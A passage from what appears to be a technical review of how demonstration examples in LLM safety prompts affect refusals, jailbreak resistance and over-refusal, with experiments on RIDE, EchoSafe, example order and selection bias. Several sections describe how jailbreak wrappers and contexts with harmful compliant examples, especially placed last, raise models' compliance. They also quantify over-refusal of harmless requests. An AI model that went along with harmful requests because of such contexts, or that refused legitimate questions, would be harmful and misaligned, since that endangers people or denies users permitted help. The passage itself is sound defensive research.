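For the CASE results in the table, the search ran on Mistral-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-3.5, which received only the finished set of examples. When the search ran on Llama-2-7B instead, GPT-3.5's scores stayed within 2.3 points of those in the table. Examples chosen on a small model can therefore be useful on a larger one. Purohit and colleagues give no results for examples chosen on GPT-3.5 itself, so it is unknown how the scores would compare. The benefit of CASE was also less consistent on Mistral-7B, where nearest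 neighbors beat it on algebra by 23.2% to 21.2% and on yes/no reasoning by half a point.

Reusing demonstrations across models is riskier for safety prompts. Two models that solve math problems in similar ways may have had very different safety training, and In-Context Defense protected Vicuna and Qwen against opposite kinds of attack. A developer could still use a small model to narrow the pool, but would have to test the final set on the deployed model.

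### When similarity loses to chance

Pecher, Srba and colleagues (2024) made a much broader comparison in *Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning*, and a later revision extended it to newer models. They tested 23 selection rules on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The models sorted texts from six datasets by news topic or by what a user wanted, with five examples for each of five categories. The baseline was random selection, with a new draw for each task.

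Similarity and diversity, the two most popular rules, were among the few that did worse than this baseline. Many of the other rules beat it, and the average gain was about 1.5 percentage points. Examples that are hard for a model to learn during training helped most. In a safety pool, these might be the borderline requests, such as a detective's question about confessions, but Pecher and colleagues did not test refusals.

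They also combined the best rules into one score, which beat CASE by an average of only 0.16 points. Both took more than three times as much computing time as choosing by similarity or diversity. Choosing from 50 labeled examples per category worked about as well as choosing from 200, but with only 10 the benefit shrank by 20 to 40%.

Similar examples can work worse than random ones. Qin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which place would be hardest to dust, with five options that included the attic and "most buildings". When the prompt contained the four nearest neighbors, all questions about dust, GPT-3.5 wrongly chose "most buildings", which was also the answer to the last example. With four unrelated examples, it correctly chose the attic. The close match had apparently encouraged the model to copy an answer instead of working one out.

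Their wider results are less persuasive. On 100 questions per dataset, random examples beat similar ones by 79 to 76 on commonsense questions, but similar ones won by 85 to 84 on yes/no reading questions and by 90 to 88 on news topics. Qin and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on the task. Differences this small could easily be chance, but the much larger gaps in the experiments with CASE support the same conclusion.

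Copying is a particular concern in a safety prompt. In the shed example, a model that copied the response from the most similar demonstration would refuse to help a man get into his own shed.

### RIDE: searching for better refusals

*RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied performance-guided search to refusal as well as helpfulness. Like URIAL, it puts three fixed examples in front of an untuned model. The pool came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals.

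The first step is to score every candidate on its own. An untuned model answers 50 practice requests, once with the candidate in the prompt and once without it. A judge, GPT-4o, rates each reply from 1 to 5 for safety and for five other qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. For each quality v, the candidate's "value impact" is the average change:

value impact = average of [v(reply with the example) − v(reply without it)].

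A safety score of 1 thus means that the example makes replies one point safer on average. The example with the highest safety score was a refusal to write insults about a classmate, followed by a suggestion to talk to a teacher or counselor. It raised safety by 1.95 points and, despite being a refusal, raised helpfulness by 0.47.

Next, GPT-4o rewrites the 20 best candidates from each source in several styles. Finally, a search for the best set of three starts with the top-ranked examples, swaps in others one at a time, and drops a line of swaps after several in a row lower the score.

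Rewriting improved ordinary helpful answers but made most refusals less effective. For helpful answers, the best style combined a friendly tone, more detail and a clear structure of introduction, points and summary. It raised the average value impact over all six qualities from 0.18 to 1.02, but had almost no effect on safety. When GPT-4o rewrote refusals in the same style, their safety impact fell from 1.93 to 0.31. The only style that improved on the original refusals, scoring 2.19, was to decline first, then give a reason, then offer guidance. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding, from replacing URIAL's refusal with GPT-4's friendly advice, that a response can become more pleasant and lose most of its value as a refusal.

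Hua and colleagues then tested the finished sets on requests not used in the search. These are the scores, out of 5, for untuned Llama-2-7B.

| Examples in the prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a system instruction | 2.24 | 2.94 |
| Three nearest neighbors from the pool | 2.75 | 3.27 |
| URIAL's three | 4.42 | 3.98 |
| RIDE, three helpful answers | 2.81 | 4.09 |
| RIDE, two helpful answers and one refusal | 4.45 | 3.95 |

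Replacing one of the three helpful answers with a refusal raised safety by 1.64 points and lowered helpfulness by only 0.14 points. Selecting nearest neighbors did badly on both safety and helpfulness. The comparison is somewhat unfair to that method, however, because the pool held only a few dozen examples and the nearest one was probably often not very near.

The examples RIDE found by searching scored about the same on safety as URIAL's hand-written ones on Llama-2-7B (4.45 and 4.42), Mistral-7B (4.89 each) and OLMo-7B (2.69 and 2.70). RIDE did better on some other measures, such as Mistral's helpfulness, which was 4.58 with RIDE and 4.41 with URIAL.

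Hua and colleagues also tested whether the initial ranking was necessary. They drew 20 random candidates from each source, put them through the same rewriting and search, and averaged the results of five such draws. They conclude that ranking is essential, and it did help with several qualities, including depth, where the value impact was 0.83 with ranked candidates and 0.59 with random ones. But the safety scores were almost identical, at 2.24 with ranked candidates and 2.23 with random ones. Ranking mattered for safety only when GPT-4o had rewritten the refusal in the friendly style, where the scores were 1.96 and 1.67. It seems that once a set contains a clear refusal with a reason and some guidance, it makes little difference which harmful request the refusal answers. Some individual draws could have done badly despite the averages, but for a developer with limited time, the result suggests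 working on the wording of one refusal before building a system to rank hundreds.

GPT-4o both rewrote the examples and judged the replies, so a bias toward its own style may have inflated RIDE's scores. The experiment also did not measure over-refusal, since the helpfulness scores come from ordinary requests.

### Looking up safety advice for each request

The main worry about using retrieval in a safety prompt is over-refusal. When a harmless request sounds dangerous, its closest neighbors are harmful requests, which are paired with refusals in a pool of well-behaved exchanges. Retrieval would therefore place the most refusals before the harmless requests that are most likely to be wrongly refused.

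The nearest thing to a test is EchoSafe, a system for models that take images as well as text, which Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, published in March 2026. (This is not the group that tested In-Context Defense on XSTest.) EchoSafe retrieves short pieces of advice instead of complete demonstrations. It begins with an empty memory and repeats four steps:

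1. Compute an embedding of the new request from its text and image.
2. Find the three most similar earlier requests and add the advice stored with them to the prompt.
3. Let the model reply.
4. Have the same model review the exchange, write a general lesson of at most 50 words, and store it with the embedding.

The review instructions require a lesson about the risk if the request was unsafe, or about how to recognize a safe case if it was safe. No person checks the lessons.

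The benchmark suits the question well because it pairs each harmful request with a harmless version, which Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 write with as few changes as possible. One pair consists of a request for tips on evading taxes and a request for tips on lowering them legally. The memory has no such pairs and stores lessons from whatever requests arrive, so a harmless request could easily retrieve a warning that the model wrote after seeing the harmful version.

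The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025. The first two rows of figures are plain averages over the benchmark's six categories of harm. The other rows come from MSSBench, a separate test of whether a model recognizes when a situation makes a request unsafe. MSSBench has one part for conversation and one for physical tasks. AdaShield retrieves nothing and uses a fixed defense prompt that tells the model to examine the image and the instruction carefully.

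| Test | Requests | No defense | AdaShield | EchoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired benchmark | Harmful, refused | 21% | 76% | 84% |
| Paired benchmark | Harmless, answered | 100% | 69% | 93% |
| MSSBench, conversation | Unsafe, handled correctly | 14% | 92% | 82% |
| MSSBench, conversation | Safe, handled correctly | 97% | 18% | 66% |
| MSSBench, physical tasks | Unsafe, handled correctly | 1% | 78% | 92% |
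| MSSBench, physical tasks | Safe, handled correctly | 100% | 49% | 39% |

On the paired benchmark, EchoSafe made the model refuse four times as many harmful requests, while it still answered 93% of their harmless counterparts. On MSSBench, however, correct handling of safe requests fell by 30 points in conversation and by 61 in physical tasks. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the average of the safe and unsafe scores, which rose in both parts, but a household robot that mishandles most safe instructions would be of little use.

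It is hard to say how much of this damage comes from retrieval. AdaShield also made the model mishandle many safe requests, so any prompt full of safety advice may have this effect. The best evidence would be a comparison with randomly retrieved advice, but Zhang and colleagues made one only on the paired benchmark. Their score is the harmonic mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones, which is zero if a model refuses everything. Qwen averaged about 34 with no defense, 80.8 with random advice and 87.9 with the most similar advice. Similarity helped, but random advice alone produced almost seven-eighths of the improvement. Even the random advice was probably fairly relevant, because by default EchoSafe starts a new memory for each category of harm.

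Another of their experiments, which is closer to retrieving demonstrations, had EchoSafe store the original questions and replies instead of lessons. The score dropped from 87.9 to 76.9, below the score with random advice. Some of the stored replies were presumably unsafe, since the undefended model refused only about a fifth of harmful requests and nobody removed its mistakes. A pool of checked refusals and helpful answers would avoid that problem and might do considerably better.

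## Setting the number, order and mix of demonstrations

A developer who has good examples still has to decide how many to include, how many should be refusals, and which should come last. In the experiments below, each of these choices changed the safe rate or over-refusal by more than ten points in at least one model. The instruction before the examples also matters, because the same examples can do no harm after one instruction and considerable harm after another.

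### Three examples after two kinds of instruction

Wang and colleagues compared a role prompt, which tells the model what it is ("a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant"), with a task prompt, which tells it what to do (give "helpful, accurate, and safe responses"). They followed each prompt with three benign demonstrations, three refusal demonstrations or no demonstrations. The test requests came from AdvBench, XSTest, HarmBench and *SG-Bench* (2024), and they wrapped every request in each of six jailbreaks.

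The table gives the safe rate on AdvBench with each instruction alone, in percent, and the change in percentage points when examples follow the instruction. Qwen3-8B appears twice because it can either answer directly or reason at length first.

| Model | Role prompt alone | Change with benign | Change with refusals | Task prompt alone | Change with benign | Change with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
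| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 94.9 | +4.3 | +3.9 | 96.0 | −1.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 | +1.0 | −1.9 | 93.1 | +4.7 | −10.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 95.5 | −0.4 | +2.2 | 92.7 | −9.7 | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 94.6 | +0.6 | +4.5 | 96.5 | −21.2 | −13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 90.8 | −5.0 | −13.2 | 77.4 | −4.9 | −15.9 |

Most of the improvement came from the instructions. With no defense, safe rates ranged from 52.0% to 86.5%, and the role prompt alone raised all of them above 90%. This left little room for examples to raise the rates further, but they could still lower them substantially. Adding three harmless exchanges after the task prompt reduced Qwen-7B-Chat's safe rate by 21.2 points to 75.3%, below the 79.0% it had with no defense. In reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B's safe rate fell when either kind of example followed either instruction.

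### What is left of the averages

Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help a role prompt and hurt a task prompt. Their averages support this more clearly than their table does, because the role averages leave out the reasoning mode and the task averages include it. The next table treats both prompts the same way. Its last column gives the paper's averages over all four benchmarks, with standard deviations.

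| Instruction and examples | Reported for AdvBench | Recomputed, without reasoning mode | Recomputed, with reasoning mode | Reported for four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role, benign | +2.0 | +1.4 | +0.1 | −0.6 ± 3.1 |
| Role, refusals | +2.2 | +2.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 ± 5.4 |
| Task, benign | −6.6 | −7.0 | −6.6 | −3.0 ± 7.6 |
| Task, refusals | −8.7 | −6.9 | −8.7 | −4.0 ± 5.4 |

The benefit for role prompts is therefore small, and it depends on ignoring the reasoning mode. The same holds beyond AdvBench. With benign demonstrations after a role prompt, the average change over the four benchmarks is +0.8 points for the four ordinary models and −0.6 once the reasoning mode joins them. (XSTest muddies these averages a little, since many of its requests are harmless and a high safe rate on them means little.)

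The evidence that examples make task prompts less safe is stronger. Examples lowered the safe rate on AdvBench in eight of ten cases, although excluding Qwen-7B-Chat reduces the average loss from benign examples from 6.6 points to about 3. The most consistent pattern, which Wang and colleagues don't emphasize, is that with examples in the prompt, the role wording was safer than the task wording in all ten comparisons, even though the task wording had been slightly better on its own for two models. This gives a developer who wants both an instruction and examples some reason to start with a role.

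Even that advice needs testing on the model in question, because benign examples made some models much easier to jailbreak in an earlier experiment. *SG-Bench* added three randomly chosen examples of ordinary instructions and answers after a role prompt and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. The attack success rate rose in all ten open models, by 8.6 points on average and by more than 16 in three of them. It fell by about one point in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harm reported in *SG-Bench* is specific to task prompts, but these figures come from role prompts.

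Both studies tested Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its attack success rate rose by 6.5 points in *SG-Bench*, but its safe rate did not change when Wang and colleagues tested it on the same collection of requests. The studies used different examples, different judges and partly different jailbreaks, any of which could explain the gap. Each study also seems to have used only one set of three benign examples, so an unlucky set could be the cause.

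### Does attention explain the losses?

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for each half of their result. For role prompts they rely on the hidden-concept account, in which examples of good behavior make a well-behaved assistant more probable. For task prompts they point to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input as it writes each word. The weights add up to one, so extra text leaves less for the instruction. If the instruction has length L₀ and the examples have length L_F, its share of the attention shrinks roughly in line with

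L₀ / (L₀ + L_F).

The role prompt has 22 words, the task prompt has 26, and the sample benign demonstration has 25. Three such demonstrations would lower the ratio to 23% for the role prompt and 26% for the task prompt, so the formula predicts slightly more damage to the role prompt. Wang and colleagues add that the opening words of a prompt attract extra attention, which would protect the role prompt. But the task prompt is in the same position and should get the same protection.

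The results for individual models are also hard to reconcile with the idea that examples do harm by taking up room. If that were the cause, two sets of similar length should do similar harm, and neither should help. But after the task prompt, Llama-2 lost 9.7 points with benign examples and none with refusals, while Qwen3-8B gained 4.7 points with benign examples and lost 10.7 with refusals. On HarmBench, benign examples after the task prompt raised Qwen3-8B's safe rate from 84.8% to 93.2%, although Wang and colleagues describe the table containing this result as showing consistent degradation. They attribute the larger average loss from refusals to the refusals' greater length, but their sample refusal is three words shorter than their sample benign exchange.

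Attention may still play a part, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure it, and they list the explanation as a hypothesis. Moving the instruction to after the examples would help test it, as would replacing the examples with neutral text of equal length. Trying several wordings of each instruction would also help. Both prompts tell the model to refuse harmful requests, so the contrast between a role and a task is less clear than the labels suggest, and some other phrase could explain the difference in results.

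In the table, Qwen3-8B did worse with refusals than with benign examples in both of its modes and after both instructions, whereas Qwen-7B-Chat did better with refusals after both instructions. The right kind of example may depend on the model's training.

The losses in reasoning mode may not be specific to safety either. In *Absurd World* (2026), a test that sets reasoning problems in strange versions of the real world, examples lowered the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to between 88% and 98%. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that eight worked examples rarely improved the reasoning of strong models and mostly affected the format of their answers. Neither result is evidence about refusals, and the pattern in the AdvBench table comes from a single small model. Still, an instruction with no examples is the sensible default for a reasoning model until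 a test shows that examples help.

### Benign demonstrations beside harmful ones

The benign examples in these tests were in otherwise clean prompts. A real conversation may already contain worse material, for example replies in which the assistant went along with harmful requests. When Dai and Patel added harmless exchanges to contexts like that, some models, but not all, became less likely to comply again. A reply counted as complying if the judge did not detect a refusal.

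To measure the effect, Dai and Patel fitted the equation

log-odds of complying = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1),

where N_h is the number of harmful examples and N_b the number of benign ones. A negative β₂ means that benign examples make compliance rarer. The estimates were −0.18 for Llama, −0.20 for Gemma, −0.01 for OLMo (not statistically significant) and +0.03 for GPT-OSS. If the logarithms are natural ones, doubling the number of benign examples cuts the odds of compliance by about 12% in Llama and 13% in Gemma, and raises them by about 2% in GPT-OSS. These are gentle effects, but they add up in a long conversation. With 64 examples in the context, a quarter of them harmful, Llama complied with about 23% of harmful requests, compared with 34% when the context was empty.

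The subject of the benign examples made little difference. Dai and Patel found the same trends whether they used ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous, or harmful requests that a model had rewritten to be innocent. So the models were responding to whether the assistant had helped with something harmful, not merely to the subject or phrasing. This helps developers a little, because they can use whatever harmless exchanges they have.

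The effect seems to depend on training. OLMo's developers publish versions of the model from several training stages, so Dai and Patel could repeat the test on each. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, benign examples made it more likely to comply with harmful requests (β₂ = +0.09). The effect disappeared after preference training, in which the model learns to favor the better of two answers, and it did not return in the final version. Apparently supervised fine-tuning had left general helpfulness linked to willingness to do harm. This is only one model family, and few companies release the intermediate versions needed for a wider check. Still, the result is a reason for care with a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning, because a prompt full of benign examples could make it more compliant in general.

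Dai and Patel found that Llama copies the format of its examples even while refusing, and Gemma does not. The same was true of an opening that signals compliance. When every example response began with "Sure I can help with that!", Llama opened 51.5% of its refusals with the phrase. Gemma did so in 0.1% of its refusals, but in 52.1% of the replies that complied. In the context where a quarter of the examples were harmful, Llama copied a neutral opening almost every time, even as its compliance dropped below the level for an empty context. Copying a format and complying with a request are therefore separate behaviors, at least in Llama, so a reply's first few words are poor evidence of what the model went on to do.

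### How many refusals: a medical example

The clearest evidence on how many demonstrations to use comes from models that answer questions about medical images. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, tested two versions of an open model, LLaVA-Med, on 660 scans and photographs, each with harmful and harmless questions. A typical harmful question asks how to exaggerate the pain suggested by a brain scan for personal gain. Because doctors' time is expensive, GPT-4o wrote the benign demonstrations and a model without safety training wrote the harmful questions, which Xue and colleagues paired with refusals. For each test question, they drew examples at random from this pool.

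Refusal demonstrations made both versions safer, but the older one began to turn away honest clinical questions. To see whether a model has become better at telling the two kinds of question apart or has merely become quicker to refuse, it helps to borrow a method from Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They calculate

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

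where H is the share of harmful requests refused and F the share of harmless ones refused. The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The value d′ measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and it is zero if the model refuses both equally often. The value c measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower c means more refusals of every kind.

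The refusal rates in this table come from Xue and colleagues, and applying the formula to them gives the values of d′.

| Refusals in the prompt | Older model: harmful refused | Older model: harmless refused | d′ | Newer model: harmful refused | Newer model: harmless refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.4% | 2.1% | 1.43 | 38.5% | 3.0% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 82.1% | 30.6% | 1.43 | 55.3% | 4.4% | 1.83 |
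| 4 | 86.6% | 22.8% | 1.85 | 57.4% | 4.6% | 1.87 |
| 8 | 78.7% | 12.8% | 1.93 | 54.9% | 4.7% | 1.80 |
| 16 | 67.4% | 6.3% | 1.98 | 52.7% | 4.7% | 1.74 |

Adding two refusals to the prompt tripled the older model's refusals of harmful questions but left d′ unchanged. The model became much more likely to refuse any question (c fell from 1.3 to −0.2) and was no better at recognizing harmful ones. With more refusals in the prompt, it distinguished harmful from harmless questions better and over-refused far less, but it also answered more harmful questions than it had with four. The newer model gained less protection, with a much smaller increase in over-refusal.

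These values are approximate, because the rates are averages over eleven kinds of image and the judge only matched words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which can mistake an answer for a refusal. In both models, protection peaked at four demonstrations. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the hidden-concept account, under which every further refusal should make a cautious assistant more probable.

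Gupta and Tanwisuth found something similar for instructions. Across 13 models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, different system prompts mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse and had smaller, less consistent effects on d′. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test demonstrations, but In-Context Defense can have the same effect. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, it made DeepSeek-V2-Lite accept fewer harmful requests but raised its rate of outright refusals of harmless ones from 6.8% to 11.7%.

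How much over-refusal is acceptable depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that one in 100 questions to the older medical model is harmful. Over 10,000 questions, a prompt with four refusal demonstrations would stop about 19 more harmful answers than a prompt with sixteen, but it would also turn away about 1,600 more harmless questions. Few hospitals would accept that unless the harm were grave.

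Xue and colleagues propose mixing refusals with benign demonstrations as a compromise for prompts with room for only a few examples. They used four demonstrations in total and varied the number of refusals from zero to four. More refusals led to fewer harmful answers but more over-refusal, so developers can adjust the balance by changing the share of refusals. The results are reported only as curves, which makes it hard to judge how good the trade-off is.

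Sixteen benign demonstrations on their own raised the older model's refusal rate on harmful questions from 27.4% to 39.2%, while its refusal rate on harmless ones fell slightly, from 2.1% to 1.7%. Refusal demonstrations gave much more protection, but this result, together with those for Llama and Gemma, suggests that benign demonstrations are also useful in a safety prompt.

### Which example comes last

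When a prompt contains both kinds of example, the model tends to follow the kind that comes last. Xue and colleagues tried three orders for their mixtures. Models gave the fewest harmful answers when the refusals came last, but they also refused the most harmless questions. Putting the refusals first led to the least over-refusal, but the attack success rate stayed close to that of an undefended model. Xue and colleagues adopted a random order, which gave results between the two.

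Dai and Patel saw the same tendency in contexts with 32 benign and 32 harmful examples, where compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last. Rearranging the same examples changed the compliance rate by 35 points in Gemma, about 19 in Llama and about 13 in OLMo, but by no more than two in GPT-OSS. Compliance was nearly the same whether the harmful examples came at the beginning or in the middle, so the effect depended on whether any of them were close to the final request.

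A developer may therefore be able to change a model's behavior substantially just by choosing a different last example. Ending the prompt with a refusal tends to make the model more cautious, and ending it with a helpful answer tends to make it less so. Tests of mixed prompts can also mislead if the order is always the same, because an apparent effect of the mixture may come from the last example.

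The position of the whole block of examples can matter too. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept five examples in a fixed order and moved them between the start and end of the system prompt and the start and end of the user's message. In one small model, Qwen-1.5B, this changed up to 45.5% of the answers on a news-sorting task. Placing the examples early usually gave the best accuracy, and placing them after the question made answers least stable. There were exceptions. Llama-3-70B, for example, did better on math problems when the examples followed the question. The study measured accuracy, not refusal, but a developer who moves a tested set of example refusals from the conversation into the system prompt should test it again.

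### Settings to vary before fixing a prompt

The best settings differ so much between models that a developer has to find them on the model they will deploy. These are the ones worth varying:

- **The instruction.** Try a role wording and a task wording, each without examples. This is the baseline that any set of examples has to beat, and for a reasoning model it may turn out to be the best prompt.
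- **The number of examples.** Try two, four, eight and sixteen. Results with two can be misleading, as they were for the older medical model.
- **The mix.** Try all refusals, all benign, and half of each.
- **The last example.** For the half-and-half prompts, try ending with a refusal and ending with a helpful answer.

Trying every combination takes 34 prompts, because each of the two instructions is tested alone and with every pairing of four set sizes and four arrangements. With 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests per prompt, this produces 13,600 responses, which is manageable for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one. A smaller search would choose the instruction first, then compare four refusals with a set of two refusals and two helpful answers in both orders, and add more demonstrations only if over-refusal is a problem. This could miss a good combination, since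 the settings affect one another.

The harmful requests should include some with jailbreaks and some without, and the harmless ones should include questions that sound dangerous. A developer shouldn't give much weight to small differences in the safe rate. With 200 requests and a safe rate of 90%, the standard error is about two points, which is as large as the average gain Wang and colleagues report for adding examples to a role prompt.

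## How hand-picked demonstrations inflate results

A developer who tries 34 prompts will pick the one with the highest score, and that score will usually overstate how well the prompt works. This is because scores vary partly by luck, and the highest score tends to have benefited from it. Even an honest researcher can inflate results in the same way by trying several sets of example refusals and reporting the best.

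### The best of twenty

Suppose that twenty sets of demonstrations all have a true safe rate of 90%, and a researcher scores each set on its own sample of 100 harmful requests. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best set will score about

90 + 1.87 × 3 = 95.6%.

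The exact binomial calculation gives 95.2%, because safe rates near 100% have little room to rise. By either calculation, the researcher would overstate safety by more than five percentage points. The false improvement looks even larger when expressed as an attack success rate, which appears to fall from 10% to 4.4%.

On 100 new requests, the winning set would average 90%, like all the others, and have only about a 2% chance of scoring 96% or more. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that it occurs whenever researchers compare several prompts on the same labeled data and keep the best. More requests reduce the bias and more candidate sets increase it, as these expected scores for the best set show.

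| Sets tried | 100 requests per set | 400 requests per set | 1,600 requests per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.5% | 91.7% | 90.9% |
| 20 | 95.6% | 92.8% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 93.8% | 91.9% |

A hundred sets is a small fraction of the 161,700 sets of three that can be drawn from a pool of 100 exchanges. CASE, the search method from Purohit and colleagues, is designed for choosing among very large numbers of sets.

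In practice, researchers usually score every set on the same requests. Part of the luck is then common to all of them, since an easy batch of requests raises all twenty scores together and has no influence on which set wins. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, divide the error in this way, into a part that the candidates share and a part that belongs to each one. Only the separate parts create the bias. If the scores of any two sets have correlation r, the expected excess is

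1.87 × 3 × √(1 − r),

which is 4.0 points when r is 0.5 and 2.8 points when r is 0.75. It reaches zero only if all the sets succeed and fail on exactly the same requests. The shared error does not favor high scores on average, but it can still make the winner's score wrong, because an easy batch makes every set look safer than it is.

*The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) measured the bias with real prompts. Li and Long combined four instructions, four ways of choosing demonstrations and four layouts into 64 prompt configurations, and had Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. They then picked the configuration with the fewest errors on 64 shared questions and tested it on several hundred new ones. On average, its error rate was 2.3 points higher on the new questions for Qwen and 2.8 points higher for GPT-4.1-mini. In the worst 5% of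 selections, the gap was more than 7 points.

If 64 equally good recipes each had a 10% error rate and were tested on separate sets of 64 questions, the expected gap would be about 9 points. Part of the difference between the observed and expected gaps arises because the recipes shared the same questions. The recipes also weren't equally good. On Qwen, their error rates ranged from 9% to 37%, so the worst ones had almost no chance of scoring best by luck.

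Sets of demonstrations can also differ in quality. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026), Qwen-235B-A22B did better on the same test with examples that pointed to a single rule than with examples that fitted several. The highest-scoring set may therefore be better than average, though by less than its score suggests.

It is possible to correct a winner's score without a fresh test, but the correction is expensive. For M candidates scored on the same k requests, a bound given by Li and Long allows for a gap of up to

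√[(ln M + ln 20) / (2k)]

at 95% confidence. For twenty sets and 100 requests this is 17 points, compared with 12 for a single set chosen in advance. The bound has to cover the worst case, so it is far larger than the typical bias, and a developer would learn more by testing on new requests.

### How much data went into the choice

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) raised a related objection in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*. Researchers were reporting that models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but they had often used many more to choose the wording of the prompt. Perez and colleagues tested what happens when someone has only five examples in total.

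The main task was to complete facts of 41 types, such as a person's birthplace, with about twelve candidate prompts for each type. The nine models ranged from an 82-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to GPT-3. One selection method, cross-validation, hid each of the five examples in turn, measured how well the model predicted it from the other four, and kept the prompt with the best average. In the other method, the model predicted each example from those before it.

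Both methods barely beat a random choice. The prompts they chose were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompts found using held-out data, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing. Cross-validation also had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13% compared with an average prompt. Increasing the number of examples to 40 did not consistently improve results.

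Perez and colleagues found the same weakness in ADAPET, a method that trains a model on 32 examples. Its performance dropped by 2 to 10% across eight tasks without held-out data for choosing the training settings. Its average score fell from 77.2 to about 73, below two older methods that it had appeared to beat.

The winner's curse probably makes the gap of 5 to 7 points somewhat too large here too, because the best prompt seems to have been selected on the same test examples used to calculate its reported accuracy. The comparison with random choice does not have this flaw, and it is more worrying for anyone who picks refusal demonstrations after trying them on a few requests.

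Hand-picking demonstrations also affects what a safety paper can claim. The claim "three refusals are enough" is fair if the researchers wrote three refusals and tested them. If they used 500 labeled requests to find those three, the method needs 503 examples, and a reader with only three should expect worse results.

### Newer models show the same bias

Several experiments from 2026 compare a prompt's score on the items used to choose it with its score on new ones. The most thorough is by Hu and Tang, who had Qwen2.5 models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. When the program used 16 questions to compare versions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 held-out ones. With 256 questions the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang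 wrote down their hypotheses before the runs, so they are unlikely to have picked an analysis because it flattered their results.

Another test applied GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, to the newer Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows GEPA's average gains, in percentage points, when it used 16 questions to choose prompts.

| Task | Gain on the 16 questions | Gain on 600 held-out questions |
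|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' questions | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| School math | 6.2 | −0.9 |

A developer who saw only the middle column would think GEPA had helped on all three tasks. The bias remained large when GEPA started from a prompt that was already good. In that case, GEPA appeared to add 25 points on each of the two sorting tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

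Small selection sets can hide differences between prompts as well as exaggerate them. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.3 points on 120 new ones. Some gains do hold up on new topics. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt that won on 24 tasks also raised the average score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about entirely different topics, although the gain was smaller than on the original 24.

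None of these experiments involved refusals. The statistical argument applies to any task, but the size of the bias varies by task, so a safety researcher has to measure it on refusals and can't infer it from an experiment on bank queries.

### Overlap between the pool and the test

Demonstrations can also inflate scores when the test contains near-copies of them. If the prompt shows a refusal to write a tutorial on stealing bank details, and the test includes a request for a guide to stealing bank details, the model's refusal is little evidence of how it handles other requests.

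Safety benchmarks are especially prone to near-duplicate requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of requests within a benchmark. More than 45% of the requests in AdvBench had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% had an almost exact copy at 0.99. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of a same-sized sample from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates at that threshold, but the rate was still 16%, compared with 3.5% for its math sample.

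The effect of overlap between demonstrations and test requests depends on whether the demonstrations are fixed or retrieved for each request. With a fixed set of two or three refusals, overlap affects only the test requests that resemble those few, so the original tests of In-Context Defense probably gained only a little from exact overlap, even though they took both demonstrations and test requests from AdvBench. The risk is much greater with retrieval. If the pool is the rest of AdvBench, close to half of the test requests could come with a near-copy and its correct response.

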